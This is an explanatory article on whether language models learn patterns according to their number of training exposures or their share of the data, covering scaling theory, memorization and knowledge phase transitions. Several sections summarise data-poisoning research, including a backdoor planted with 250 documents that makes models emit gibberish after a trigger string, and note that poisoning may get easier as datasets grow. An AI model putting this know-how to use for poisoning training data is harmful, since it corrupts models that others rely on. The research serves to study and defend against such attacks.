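# Number of exposures versus share of the training data in what models learn

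## What are exposure count and data share, and when can they be told apart?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It learns some of what the training text contains, such as facts, turns of phrase, whole passages and habits of response, while other material leaves no measurable trace. Frequency has much to do with which material is learned, but it can mean two things. The *exposure count* of a pattern is the number of times it occurs in the data that a model trains on, including repeats. Its *data share* is the fraction of that data it makes up. A pattern can be anything that recurs, such as a sentence, a fact in several wordings or a type of document.

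If the count decides what a model learns, a thousand copies of a falsehood have the same effect in a small dataset as in an enormous one, but if the share decides, they have much less effect in the enormous one. Developers keep enlarging their datasets, so the answer affects whether growth alone makes rare material harmless, such as a leaked password or text that an attacker planted.

### How training works

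A program called a tokenizer first cuts the training text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its *loss* there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, and it grows as the probability shrinks. The model computes its probabilities with *parameters*, or weights, which are numbers that set the strength of the connections between its units. A model's size is its number of parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes learning as adjusting these weights when the model makes mistakes.

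The training algorithm adjusts the parameters one batch of text at a time. It averages the loss over the batch's tokens, computes which direction to move each parameter to lower that average, and moves them all slightly. This is one *gradient step*. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a study of memorization, used batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens per step. Its models trained on 100 billion tokens in 48,000 steps and on 500 billion in 238,500 steps. A larger recent run, described in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), covered 7.1 trillion tokens in batches of about 16.8 million, or roughly 423,000 steps. An *epoch* is one full pass over a dataset. Pre-training is the long first stage on broad data. Fine-tuning is a shorter later stage on a narrower dataset, and it may run for several epochs.

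Over many steps, the algorithm reduces the *expected loss*, the prediction error averaged over the training distribution. If pattern 1 makes up a share f₁ of the data and the model's loss on it is ℓ₁, and so on for the other patterns, the expected loss is f₁ℓ₁ + f₂ℓ₂ + f₃ℓ₃ + …, so each pattern's loss is weighted by its share of the data.

Developers also have to choose a model size and an amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between the two, and concluded that they should grow in equal proportion. Their own model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Training at about that ratio is called *compute-optimal*. The best ratio may be lower, since *Language Models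 Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) puts it at 10 to 12. The exact ratio matters little for comparing count with share, as long as it is constant, so that a model twice as large gets twice the data. Many developers now use far more data per parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters trained on at least 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

### The identity that links them

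Write *n* for the exposure count, *f* for the data share and *D* for the amount of data the model trains on. Then

*n* = *f* × *D*.

*n* and *D* have to be in the same units. If *D* is a number of examples, *n* is the number of examples that show the pattern. If *D* is a number of tokens, *n* is the number of occurrences multiplied by their length in tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) put 250 *poisoned* documents, written to give the model an unwanted behaviour, into the training data of models of several sizes. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000. They make up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens in a compute-optimal run for the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in such a run for the largest, which has 13 billion parameters.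 The count is the same in both cases, but the share differs by a factor of about 22. In a run of 7.1 trillion tokens, the same documents would make up 0.000006%.

A second epoch over the same dataset doubles both the exposure count *n* and the total *D*, so the share *f* doesn't change. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model for ten epochs on data with 5,000 poisoned examples, which gave it 50,000 poisoned exposures. They also remark that people usually describe the strength of a poisoning attack as a fraction of the data, which assumes the share explanation before anyone has tested it.

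Calculating the update from a single exposure doesn't involve the size of the dataset. If one of those 1,680-token documents appears in a batch of 16.8 million tokens, it supplies 0.01% of the tokens in that step, however much text the rest of the run contains. This is the intuition behind the count explanation, which treats each exposure as one push on the model's parameters. If data share matters, most of its effect must come from the other steps, in which different text changes the same parameters.

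### Why a single run cannot decide

Within one training run, *D* is the same for every pattern. If pattern A has ten times the count of pattern B, it also has ten times the share, so ranking patterns by count or by share gives the same order.

The order in which a model learns patterns does not help distinguish exposure count from data share either. In well-shuffled data, a pattern with share *f* has appeared about *f* × *t* times after *t* tokens. If a model learns a pattern once its count reaches some threshold *n*\*, it does so after about *n*\*/*f* tokens, so it learns common patterns first. It would also learn common patterns first if training instead favoured patterns with a large weight in the expected loss.

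Many otherwise careful studies have this limit. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) defines exposure as the cumulative number of occurrences up to a given training step, and includes a tally for 215 countries and territories in the training data of the open model OLMo-2-13B. A few names, such as the United States and France, are very common, and most are rare. The hypothesis is that these frequencies shape which shortcuts a model adopts and in what order, but either count or share could explain such an order. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) plots the recall of facts against the number of times a model has encountered them in about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For a finished run, dividing the horizontal axis by 5 billion would convert count to share without changing the shape of the curve. *LMEnt* (2025), which traces facts through pre-training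 data, reports better recall for frequent facts, but also patterns of learning and forgetting within a run that frequency alone, whether measured as count or share, does not explain. One reason may be when a fact enters training.

Comparing several runs of the same length can't separate the effect of exposure count from that of data share. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with clean ones at the same token budget and found that the damage to ordinary text prediction grows roughly as a power of the poison rate, Cεᵃ. The rate ε is a share, *n*/*D*, so when *D* is fixed, the damage also follows a power law in *n* with the same exponent. Their fit therefore doesn't show whether the damage depends on the count or the share.

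### Three designs that can separate them

Exposure count and data share can be told apart only if *D* changes. There are three ways to change *D* while holding the model size constant.

| Design | Exposure count | Data share | If the count decides | If the share decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution: keep *n*, enlarge *D* | constant | falls | no change | the effect weakens |
| Growth at constant share: keep *f*, enlarge *D* | rises | constant | the effect strengthens | no change |
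| Grid: vary *n* and *f* independently | varies | varies | runs with equal *n* agree | runs with equal *f* agree |

*Dilution* means adding other data while the exposure count stays the same. In a study based on dilution, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, totaling 79.9 million tokens including duplicates, into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The larger corpus reduced the texts' share from 0.08% to 0.016% and the average number of insertions per batch from 17 to 3.4. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each corpus, so each comparison between corpora holds model size fixed.

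Dilution changes more than the share, though. A text with 256 copies appears about every 190 steps in the shorter run and about every 930 in the longer one. The longer gaps allow more *forgetting*, the loss of what the model learned from an exposure as it trains on other data. A weaker effect in the larger corpus could come from these gaps or from the pattern's smaller weight in the expected loss, and we can't tell which from dilution alone. The longer run also has more gradient steps. Clarke and colleagues controlled for this in their own dilution experiment, which mixed 5,000 poisoned examples with as many as 100,000 clean ones. They trained another model on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture had taken.

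When a developer takes a larger sample of the same web, the count of a naturally occurring pattern grows while its share stays constant. A false belief that appears in one page out of a million still does so after the sample grows tenfold, but the model now trains on ten times as many copies. As an extreme check, Clarke and colleagues took a dataset in which every example was poisoned and enlarged it twentyfold, so the share stayed at 100%. Extra epochs also raise the count at a constant share, but they repeat examples instead of adding new ones, and a repeat may not have the same effect as a new example.

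In a grid, the experimenter sets the amounts of poison and clean data separately. Souly and colleagues did this in fine-tuning, with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples and a model of 8 billion parameters throughout. Plotting the results against count and then against share shows which measure makes the curves for different dataset sizes overlap. They also used a variant in pre-training that takes less compute, resuming the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model at poison rates from 0.1% to 5.0%. These runs were all equally long, so the final count is proportional to the share, and the final results can't separate the two. But a run at 5.0% reaches any given count after a fiftieth of the data that a run at 0.1% needs. Comparing runs when each has reached the same count therefore holds count fixed while share varies.

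### When the model grows with the data

Compute-optimal training suggests a different experiment, in which the count stays fixed as models get larger and each model is trained on the amount of data suited to its size. Souly and colleagues did this in their main pre-training experiment, which tests how many documents an attacker would need to poison the next, larger model. But the experiment does not cleanly separate the effects of count and share, because larger models learn more from each exposure. Wei and colleagues found measurable memorization at fewer copies in their 8-billion-parameter model than in their 1-billion-parameter one. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) similarly attributes the gap in factual knowledge between that family's smaller and larger models to larger models retaining more knowledge during pre-training.

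So a flat result across model sizes could mean that the share is irrelevant, or that the falling share weakens the effect and the growing model fully restores it. For example, suppose the strength of an effect depended only on the share multiplied by the model size, *f* × *N*. Since *f* is *n*/*D*, this equals *n* × *N*/*D*, and in compute-optimal training *N*/*D* is always 1/20. The strength would then depend on *n*/20, and so only on the count, even though a tenfold dilution at a fixed model size would cut *f* × *N* to a tenth.

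No one has shown that learning follows this rule, and real effects are unlikely to cancel so exactly, but a series of compute-optimal runs could not rule it out. Souly and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that larger models are more sample-efficient. They also trained their 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and on double the compute-optimal data. These extra runs are true dilution experiments because they vary *D* fourfold at a fixed model size. The full series varies *D* more than twentyfold, but model size also grows.

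### What counts as having learned something

"The model learned it" can refer to different observations. The most sensitive is a lower loss, which means the model predicts a text somewhat better than comparable texts it never trained on. *Verbatim memorization* is a stricter measure because the model has to reproduce the text word for word when given its beginning. Wei and colleagues measured both on Wikipedia passages. In their 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a passage were enough for a significant difference in loss. It took 16 copies before the model was measurably more likely to produce an exact 100-token continuation from the first 50 tokens. The number of exposures needed to learn a passage therefore depends on which measure is used.

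Knowing a fact is different again, because a model may complete a familiar sentence but fail when a question is worded differently. The texts that Wei and colleagues inserted included template-based biographies of fictional people, each with a long identification code. Their models could generate the code when given all the preceding text of the biography, but not from the person's name alone. Researchers also use different criteria for when a fact has been learned. *LMEnt* counts a fact as learned if the model answers at least one question about it correctly. *From Data to Knowledge* avoids defining a single moment of learning, since a model may answer correctly at one point in training and incorrectly later.

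Other experiments measure triggered behaviour. A *backdoor* is an unwanted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In the experiment with 250 documents, the behaviour was producing gibberish after a certain string of characters. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger made the model's output far less predictable, by a margin they had set on a standard scale. By that criterion, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Experiments on damage to general ability, such as those of Halder and colleagues, measure average loss on clean text instead of triggered behaviour.

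Whether an experiment detects dilution can depend on what it measures. If a model already answers every question correctly at 256 copies, a fivefold larger corpus may leave the score at 100% even though the loss on those texts rises. A test of exact reproduction may instead score zero with both corpora. In either case, the unchanged score could be mistaken for evidence that only the exposure count matters, so an experiment has to include exposure counts at which the score can still change.

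### What is at stake as datasets grow

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the datasets used to train language models grow 3.7-fold a year and that the largest contain tens of trillions of words. At that rate, material with a fixed number of copies would lose nearly three quarters of its share in one year and more than nine tenths in two. Examples include a leaked document and a batch of pages that an attacker has placed on the web and does not add to. Material that grows at the same rate as the web keeps its share while its number of copies rises.

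Researchers have drawn different advice from their experiments. Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus to protect against memorization, based on tests of how well models recalled inserted texts at fixed model sizes. Souly and colleagues warn that poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because an attacker has more places to plant a text and needs hardly any more copies of it. Their warning is based on tests of triggered behaviours, and their largest experiment increased the size of the model along with the data.

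## Why would training on average loss teach frequent patterns first?

The expected loss weights each pattern's loss by its data share, and its gradient has the same weights. A *gradient* is a list with one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss changes as that parameter changes. With shares f₁, f₂, … and losses ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, the average gradient is

f₁∇ℓ₁ + f₂∇ℓ₂ + f₃∇ℓ₃ + …,

where ∇ℓ₁ is the gradient of the first pattern's own loss, and so on. If two patterns are equally hard and the model knows neither, the one that is ten times as common contributes ten times as much to the average gradient. Once the model predicts a pattern well, that pattern's own gradient shrinks towards zero, and rarer patterns supply most of what remains. So the model learns common patterns first.

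Suppose that patterns don't interfere with one another and that each step moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient. Progress on a pattern is then proportional to its share *f*, and the time to learn it is proportional to 1/*f*, just as if every pattern needed the same number of exposures. Under these assumptions, a pattern's share matters only because it determines how quickly exposures accumulate. Share matters beyond the count only if patterns compete for the same updates, or if the model runs out of capacity or forgets between exposures.

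### The quantization model

Frequency-ordered learning is the basis of a theory by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow, while particular abilities often appear suddenly. They assume that knowledge and skills come in discrete units, or *quanta*, which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta reduce the average loss more than others, and a well-trained model acquires the most useful ones first. Finally, they assume that the frequencies follow a power law. If *k* is a quantum's rank, the share of examples that call for it is

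p_k ∝ 1/kᵅ⁺¹,

where α is a positive number and a larger α makes the frequencies fall faster.

Suppose that learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. A model that has learned the first *m* quanta still has a higher loss on the examples that need the others, whose shares add up to roughly a constant times 1/mᵅ. The loss above its floor therefore follows a power law in *m*, and the smooth curve is the sum of many small, sudden improvements. The number of quanta a model can learn depends on whichever resource is scarce.

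| Scarce resource | Assumption | Quanta learned | Exponent of the loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, *N* | Each quantum takes up *C* parameters | *N*/*C* | α |
| Training examples, *D* | Each quantum needs τ examples in the training set | proportional to (*D*/τ) to the power 1/(α+1) | α/(α+1) |
| Training steps, *S* | Learning time is proportional to 1/p_k | proportional to *S* to the power 1/(α+1) | α/(α+1) |

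With α = 0.4, for example, ten times as much data lets a model learn about 5.2 times as many quanta and cuts the loss above the floor to about 52% of its former value.

### A count rule in a theory of frequency

The data-limited case does require a minimum number of examples per skill. A training set of *D* examples contains about *D* × p_k that call for quantum *k*, and the model learns the quantum if this number reaches τ. This number is the count *n* = *f* × *D*, so in this case the theory contains a count rule. The share only determines how large a dataset has to be before it contains τ examples. Michaud and colleagues apply this to training over several epochs and define τ by the examples in the training set, so repeats don't count toward it.

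When the number of parameters is the limit, a model with room for *N*/*C* quanta learns the most frequent ones. It doesn't learn a quantum that ranks too low, however many examples of it the dataset contains. Whether a quantum is learned therefore depends on its share of the data, which determines its rank.

The threshold can't be inferred from the shape of a scaling curve, because changing τ from 1 to 1,000 shifts the curve without changing its slope. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, had earlier analysed a learner that needs to see each feature only once and found the same exponent, α/(α+1). There are reasons to expect a threshold above one. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, study data built from layers of rules and assume that a learner acquires a rule only when there is enough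 training data to detect the rule's effect on correlations.

Michaud and colleagues tested their theory on an artificial task. Each input contained a label for one of 500 subtasks and 100 random bits. Each subtask used its own set of three bits, and the network had to predict whether their sum was odd or even. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly from most to least frequent, and learned each one rather suddenly. The number learned grew with the dataset about as predicted, as long as the count included subtasks that the network learned after its average test loss had reached its minimum.

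The prediction for training time was less accurate. Learning time grew as (1/p)^0.81 instead of 1/p, so a subtask 100 times rarer took about 42 times as long to learn and needed fewer than half as many exposures. This contradicts a strict count rule, but it doesn't show that a low share makes each exposure less effective. Rare subtasks needed fewer exposures, perhaps because the network learned them after it had finished with the common ones.

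The evidence is weaker for language models. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest of the Pythia models, a suite of open language models, and treated each group as a candidate quantum. The group sizes fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, compared with a predicted slope of −1.08. On most tokens, loss dropped at several model sizes rather than at just one. The researchers attribute this to several quanta contributing to one prediction, but concede that learning may simply be gradual.

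More recent work supports the idea of a bottleneck, but not a sharp one. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters for several epochs on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens. The penalty for having less data grew with model size, as one would expect if small models lack room for what the extra data could teach them. A formula in which the limits on model size and data blend gradually fitted the results better than the original quantization law, in which only the scarcer resource matters.

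### A worked example

Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn any skill, and lacking a skill adds 1 bit of loss on each example that requires it. To keep the arithmetic easy, each skill below is ten times rarer than the one above it, so frequency falls faster than it would under a power law.

| Skill | Data share | Examples in a dataset of 1 million | Examples processed before the model learns it | Addition to average loss until then |
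|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets | 10% | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.1 bits |
| Writing dates | 1% | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0.01 bits |
| Chess notation | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 million | 0.001 bits |
| Morse code | 0.01% | 100 | 10 million | 0.0001 bits |

After a million examples, the model has learned everything in the mixture except Morse code. Ten million examples of the same mixture would teach it that too, even though Morse code would still be 0.01% of the data.

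If the original million examples are diluted with 9 million that contain none of these skills, the share of chess notation falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the dataset still has 1,000 examples of it. If data is the only limit, the model still learns it. The result can change if the model has room for only three skills and 5% of the enlarged dataset requires a new one, indenting code. The shares are then 5% for indenting, 1% for brackets, 0.1% for dates and 0.01% for chess notation. A model that learns skills in order of share until it runs out of room leaves out chess notation, even though its number of exposures hasn't changed.

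### Competition for the same updates

The calculation for training steps assumes that the model learns skills in parallel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found otherwise when they trained a small network on two unrelated tasks, one with ten times the weight of the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn as the common one, not ten times as long, and rapid progress on it began only when the network had finished learning the common task. They call this the *domino effect*.

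They explain it with a *geometry model*, which replaces the network with a point in a space of parameters. Each skill is a direction in that space, the skill level is the distance moved along it, and the total loss is the sum of the skills' losses weighted by frequency. How long each skill takes to learn depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each parameter in proportion to its gradient, so the time to learn a skill with share *p* is roughly proportional to 1/*p*. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount. While the common skill's gradient is much larger, it determines nearly all the signs. Once it shrinks, the rare skill's gradient determines them and that skill advances at full speed, so the delay is about the same however rare the skill is. Adam, the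 usual optimizer for language models, fell in between. Michaud and colleagues also used Adam, which may be why they measured an exponent of 0.81.

The optimizer matters in more realistic settings too. Kunstner and colleagues (2024) found in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* that SGD makes slow progress when rare classes, such as rare words, together make up much of the data. Adam consistently did better, and giving rare classes more weight helped SGD.

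Liu and colleagues also wrote down a simpler *resource model*. Let *u* be the part of a skill that the network has yet to learn, which starts at 1 and falls towards 0. For skill *i*,

rate of decrease of uᵢ = η × pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀),

where η sets the overall speed and N₀ stands for wasted effort, which grows with the noise in the gradients. While common skills are unfinished, they make the denominator large and a rare skill advances slowly. After that, the outcome depends on N₀. If it is much smaller than pᵢuᵢ, the fraction is close to 1 and the rare skill advances at full speed whatever its share. If N₀ is much larger, progress per step is proportional to pᵢ, and total progress again depends on the exposure count. So in this model dilution does most harm when the added text brings common skills that the network has yet to learn.

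In the limit of no waste and very unequal frequencies, this becomes the *domino model*. The network learns skills one after another, spending equally long on each, so it finishes the *k*th skill after a time proportional to *k*. The exponent for training steps rises from α/(α+1) to α, the same as for parameters. Published scaling laws don't settle whether the quantization model or the domino model is right. The original fit to the Chinchilla experiments gave exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. Given the parameter exponent of 0.34, the quantization model predicts a data exponent of 0.25, and the domino model predicts 0.34. A later reanalysis of the same experiments put the data exponent at 0.37. When Liu and colleagues trained networks on the 500-subtask problem, the best Adam settings gave exponents between the two predictions.

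In these experiments, the network encounters every pattern almost constantly. With 500 subtasks, α = 0.4 and batches of 20,000, even the rarest subtask appears about once per batch on average. But in the dilution study by Wei and colleagues, copies of a text can be hundreds of steps apart. An equation based on average shares gives such a text a small effect at every step, when the model is actually trained on it only occasionally, with long gaps in between.

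### Skills that are harder or depend on others

Frequency alone would determine the order in which skills are learned only if all skills were equally difficult and independent. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) derive from the average gradient that the time to acquire a skill is proportional to κ/*p*, where *p* is the share of examples that need the skill. The *conditional complexity* κ measures how hard the skill is to learn given what the network can already do.

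On 64 tasks of equal complexity, the rank correlation between frequency and learning time was −0.80, and it was between −0.63 and −0.77 in repeat runs with other random choices. In a separate hierarchy of 60 tasks, learning time grew as 1/*p* to the power 0.98, where *p* is a task's frequency, so the number of exposures needed was almost the same for rare and common tasks. Each level of depth in the hierarchy added about 14% to the learning time.

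Minniti and colleagues also tested whether frequency can outweigh dependence, using "child" tasks whose answers build on those of "parent" tasks. The network learned the child first in none of 96 cases when the child was 1.1 times as frequent as its parent, in 7 when it was twice as frequent, and in 73 when it was five times as frequent. So a network can learn a composite task without first learning the simpler one if the composite task is frequent enough. They haven't tested the theory on natural language, and their derivation for limited data again assumes a minimum number of informative examples per skill.

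A network can also learn equally frequent tasks at different times. Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent tasks, one of which combined the answers of the other two. The network learned the combined task right after its components. When they replaced the combined task with an unrelated one that used the same number of bits, the network took much longer to learn it.

Something similar happens in real language models. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple and composite tasks during the training of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The models reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. The correlation was 0.87 between a model trained mainly on ordinary prose and one trained on a mixture with much more code. In 54 of 76 comparisons, a composite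 task emerged no earlier than its components. The stable order suggests that the tasks' difficulty and their dependence on one another matter, though basic skills may also be about equally frequent in all these mixtures.

In board games, the most frequent positions can also be the hardest to evaluate. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself. In Connect Four, the most frequent positions come early in the game and take a conventional solver by far the longest to evaluate, yet AlphaZero's errors were smallest on them. Its errors grew smoothly as positions became rarer, without the sharp boundary between learned and unlearned positions that the quantization model implies.

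### Why patterns that occur once can still matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) shows why a model that assigns labels to examples can lose accuracy by ignoring rare patterns, even though they contribute so little to the average loss. Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as pictures of one bird species from one angle, and assumes that a model often can't label a subpopulation correctly until it has seen a member. He counts an example as memorized if the model labels it correctly after training on it but probably wouldn't have after training only on the rest of the data.

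In a dataset of *D* examples with a long tail of rare subpopulations, many of the subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these are outliers that will hardly ever occur again. Others have a share of about 1/*D*, so memorizing their one example improves predictions on the rest of the subpopulation. The learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorize both to predict well on the subpopulations that recur.

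Feldman gives a numerical case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 possible items, whose frequencies are proportional to 1/rank. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. Failing to fit one of them adds little to the learner's expected error (at least 0.47/*D*), but failing to fit all of them adds about 7 percentage points. For comparison, the best achievable error with ten equally common classes is about 15%.

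The share at which memorizing stops being worthwhile is about 1/*D*, so it depends on the size of the dataset. In a sample ten times as large, an item that used to appear once appears about ten times, and even rarer items take its place in the tail. But under dilution, the benefit of memorizing a particular text falls in proportion to its share.

Memorizing a rare example may also help with more than its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's argument to cases where a model combines rare items it memorized separately. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes more theoretical support for needing to memorize such examples, but cautions that it is unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets. Feldman's theorem describes what the most accurate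 learner would do. It gives a reason to memorize a text that occurs once, but gradient descent may still fail to memorize it from a single exposure.

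## Can a model see a fact thousands of times and not learn it?

A small model can train on a fact thousands of times without learning it if the fact makes up too little of the data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) by mixing invented biographies with web text. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and varied the *mixing ratio* r, the share of training tokens that came from the biographies.

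Each biography gives a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in five sentences, or about 100 tokens. The researchers drew every value at random, so a model can't infer one from another or from the web text. Whenever a biography came up in training, they shuffled its sentences and picked one of five wordings for each. To test recall, they gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and accepted only an exact match, which guessing produces 0.44% of the time.

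### Sudden transitions

In the first experiment, models with 14 million to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies at a fixed mixing ratio. Recall stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then climbed past 60% just above it. With a higher mixing ratio, the jump came at a smaller model size.

Varying the mixing ratio at a fixed model size had a similar effect. A model with 70 million parameters, averaged over three runs, recalled 0.4% at a ratio of 0.2, 7.3% at 0.3, 27.5% at 0.35 and 58.1% at 0.45. A 410-million-parameter model with 1.28 million biographies to learn recalled almost nothing at ratios up to 0.3 and 80% at 0.4. The transition also appeared in the loss on held-out text, so the strict scoring doesn't explain it.

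These runs were all equally long, so the exposure count rose with the share. Gu and colleagues therefore extended the runs with a ratio of 0.2, to 512 billion tokens for the smaller model and 128 billion for the larger. Recall was still near zero in both, although the 70-million-parameter model had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times and the 410-million-parameter model about 200 times. At a ratio of 0.45, the smaller model had reached 58% recall after only about 450 exposures.

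Another set of runs with the 70-million-parameter model kept the exposure count the same while the share changed:

| Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Exposures per biography | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87.1% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 39.7% |
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |

In this experiment, which held model size fixed, a fourfold dilution reduced recall from 87% to the level of guessing. A rule based only on the number of exposures can't explain that drop.

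The gaps between exposures also grew, from roughly 40 steps at a ratio of 0.8 to 150 at 0.2. Gu and colleagues varied the batch size, which changes the number of steps between exposures but not the number of tokens between them. They found the same pattern, so the number of steps seems to matter little. But the amount of other text between exposures still grows as the share falls, so forgetting could contribute.

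### How training time grows

If only the number of exposures mattered, the training time needed for a given level of recall would be proportional to 1/r. For the 70-million-parameter model, this was roughly true when r was above 0.4. Below that, the time grew much faster than 1/r as r fell.

Gu and colleagues fitted an exponential formula to the time needed to reach 40% recall, using ratios of 0.3 and above:

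training time ∝ exp(1.51/r).

According to this formula, lowering the ratio from 0.4 to 0.3 makes training take about 3.5 times as long. If a fixed number of exposures were enough to learn a biography, training would take 1.33 times as long, so the formula implies that each biography needs about 2.6 times as many exposures at the lower ratio. At a ratio of 0.25, training took more than twice as long as the formula predicted.

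So a rule based on the number of exposures can hold while a pattern is common and fail once it becomes rare. The experiments show that the training required below the transition soon becomes impractical, but they don't prove that a model there would never learn the biographies.

### How much a model can store

The small models probably had room for the biographies, judging by earlier measurements of capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic biographies alone and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to store what the models had learned. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter with 1,000 exposures per fact, across a wide range of depths and widths, and about 1 bit with 100 exposures. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia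 and textbooks combined.

*Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) also reports that capacity grows in proportion to model size. In those experiments, a model memorized almost nothing in fewer than 35 epochs and approached its capacity at about 1,000. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) estimates capacity at about 2.2 bits per parameter in small models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 3.6.

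The five values in one of Gu and colleagues' biographies contain about 46 bits, so 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a 70-million-parameter model could store 140 million bits, so the biographies would have taken up only about a tenth of its capacity.

Allen-Zhu and Li also diluted the training data with seven "junk" tokens for every useful one. After 100 exposures, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did after 100 exposures without junk. With more exposures at the same share, the shortfall shrank to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures, 1.5 at 600 and 1.3 at 1,000. Extra exposures largely made up for the dilution here, unlike in Gu and colleagues' long runs.

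The material used for dilution may explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li studied dilution with knowledge that appears as rarely as once in training, which a model gains little by storing, whereas web text is full of recurring patterns that a model can keep using to lower its loss. Lack of room can't fully explain the junk result, because when Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful text, the shortfall at 100 exposures fell from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

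### Why a model would leave room for something else

Gu and colleagues explain their transitions by the model's limited capacity. In their theory, a fully trained model is the best possible learner that can store at most M bits about its data. To minimize its average loss, it uses each bit where that bit lowers the loss most. They compare this to packing a knapsack with the goods that are worth most for their weight.

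Take the biographies alone first. Suppose each fact comes up with frequency p, and all the facts together contain H bits. Storing one bit of a fact lowers the loss by one bit whenever that fact comes up, so it lowers the average loss by p. The lowest loss a learner can reach with m bits is

F₁(m) = C₁ + p × max(H − m, 0),

where C₁ is the loss that remains when it knows every fact. Every bit is worth the same until no facts are left to store, so knowledge grows steadily with capacity and there is no sudden transition.

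Now mix in web text. Let F₂(m) be the lowest loss on web text that a learner can reach with m bits. This curve flattens as m grows, because the learner stores the most useful patterns first. The overall loss weights the biographies by r and the web text by 1 − r. A bit used for biographies therefore lowers the overall loss by rp, and a bit used for web text lowers it by (1 − r) times the steepness of F₂, written −F₂′. It pays to start storing biographies only if

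rp > (1 − r) × (−F₂′(M)).

For example, suppose a fact in a biography comes up once in 10 million tokens. Storing one bit of it saves a ten-millionth of a bit per token on average. If storing one more bit about web text would save twice as much, the best learner stores no biographies at all. A larger model already has the more useful web patterns, so one more bit about web text might save only half as much as a bit about the biographies, which makes the biographies worth storing.

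The theorem gives the two ends of the transition. Write M₀ for the capacity at which −F₂′ has fallen to rp/(1 − r).

- If M is below M₀, the learner does no better on the facts than by guessing.
- If M is at least M₀ + H, it knows all of them.

A model needs only H more bits of capacity to go from learning none of the facts to learning all of them, which looks sudden when H is small compared with M₀. The theorem assumes that training has already gone on long enough, so the number of exposures doesn't appear in it, and training longer on the same mixture makes no difference.

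### The threshold frequency

To find out how rare a fact can be, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text follows a power law in capacity, as it roughly does in practice:

F₂(M) = C₂ + A/Mᵅ.

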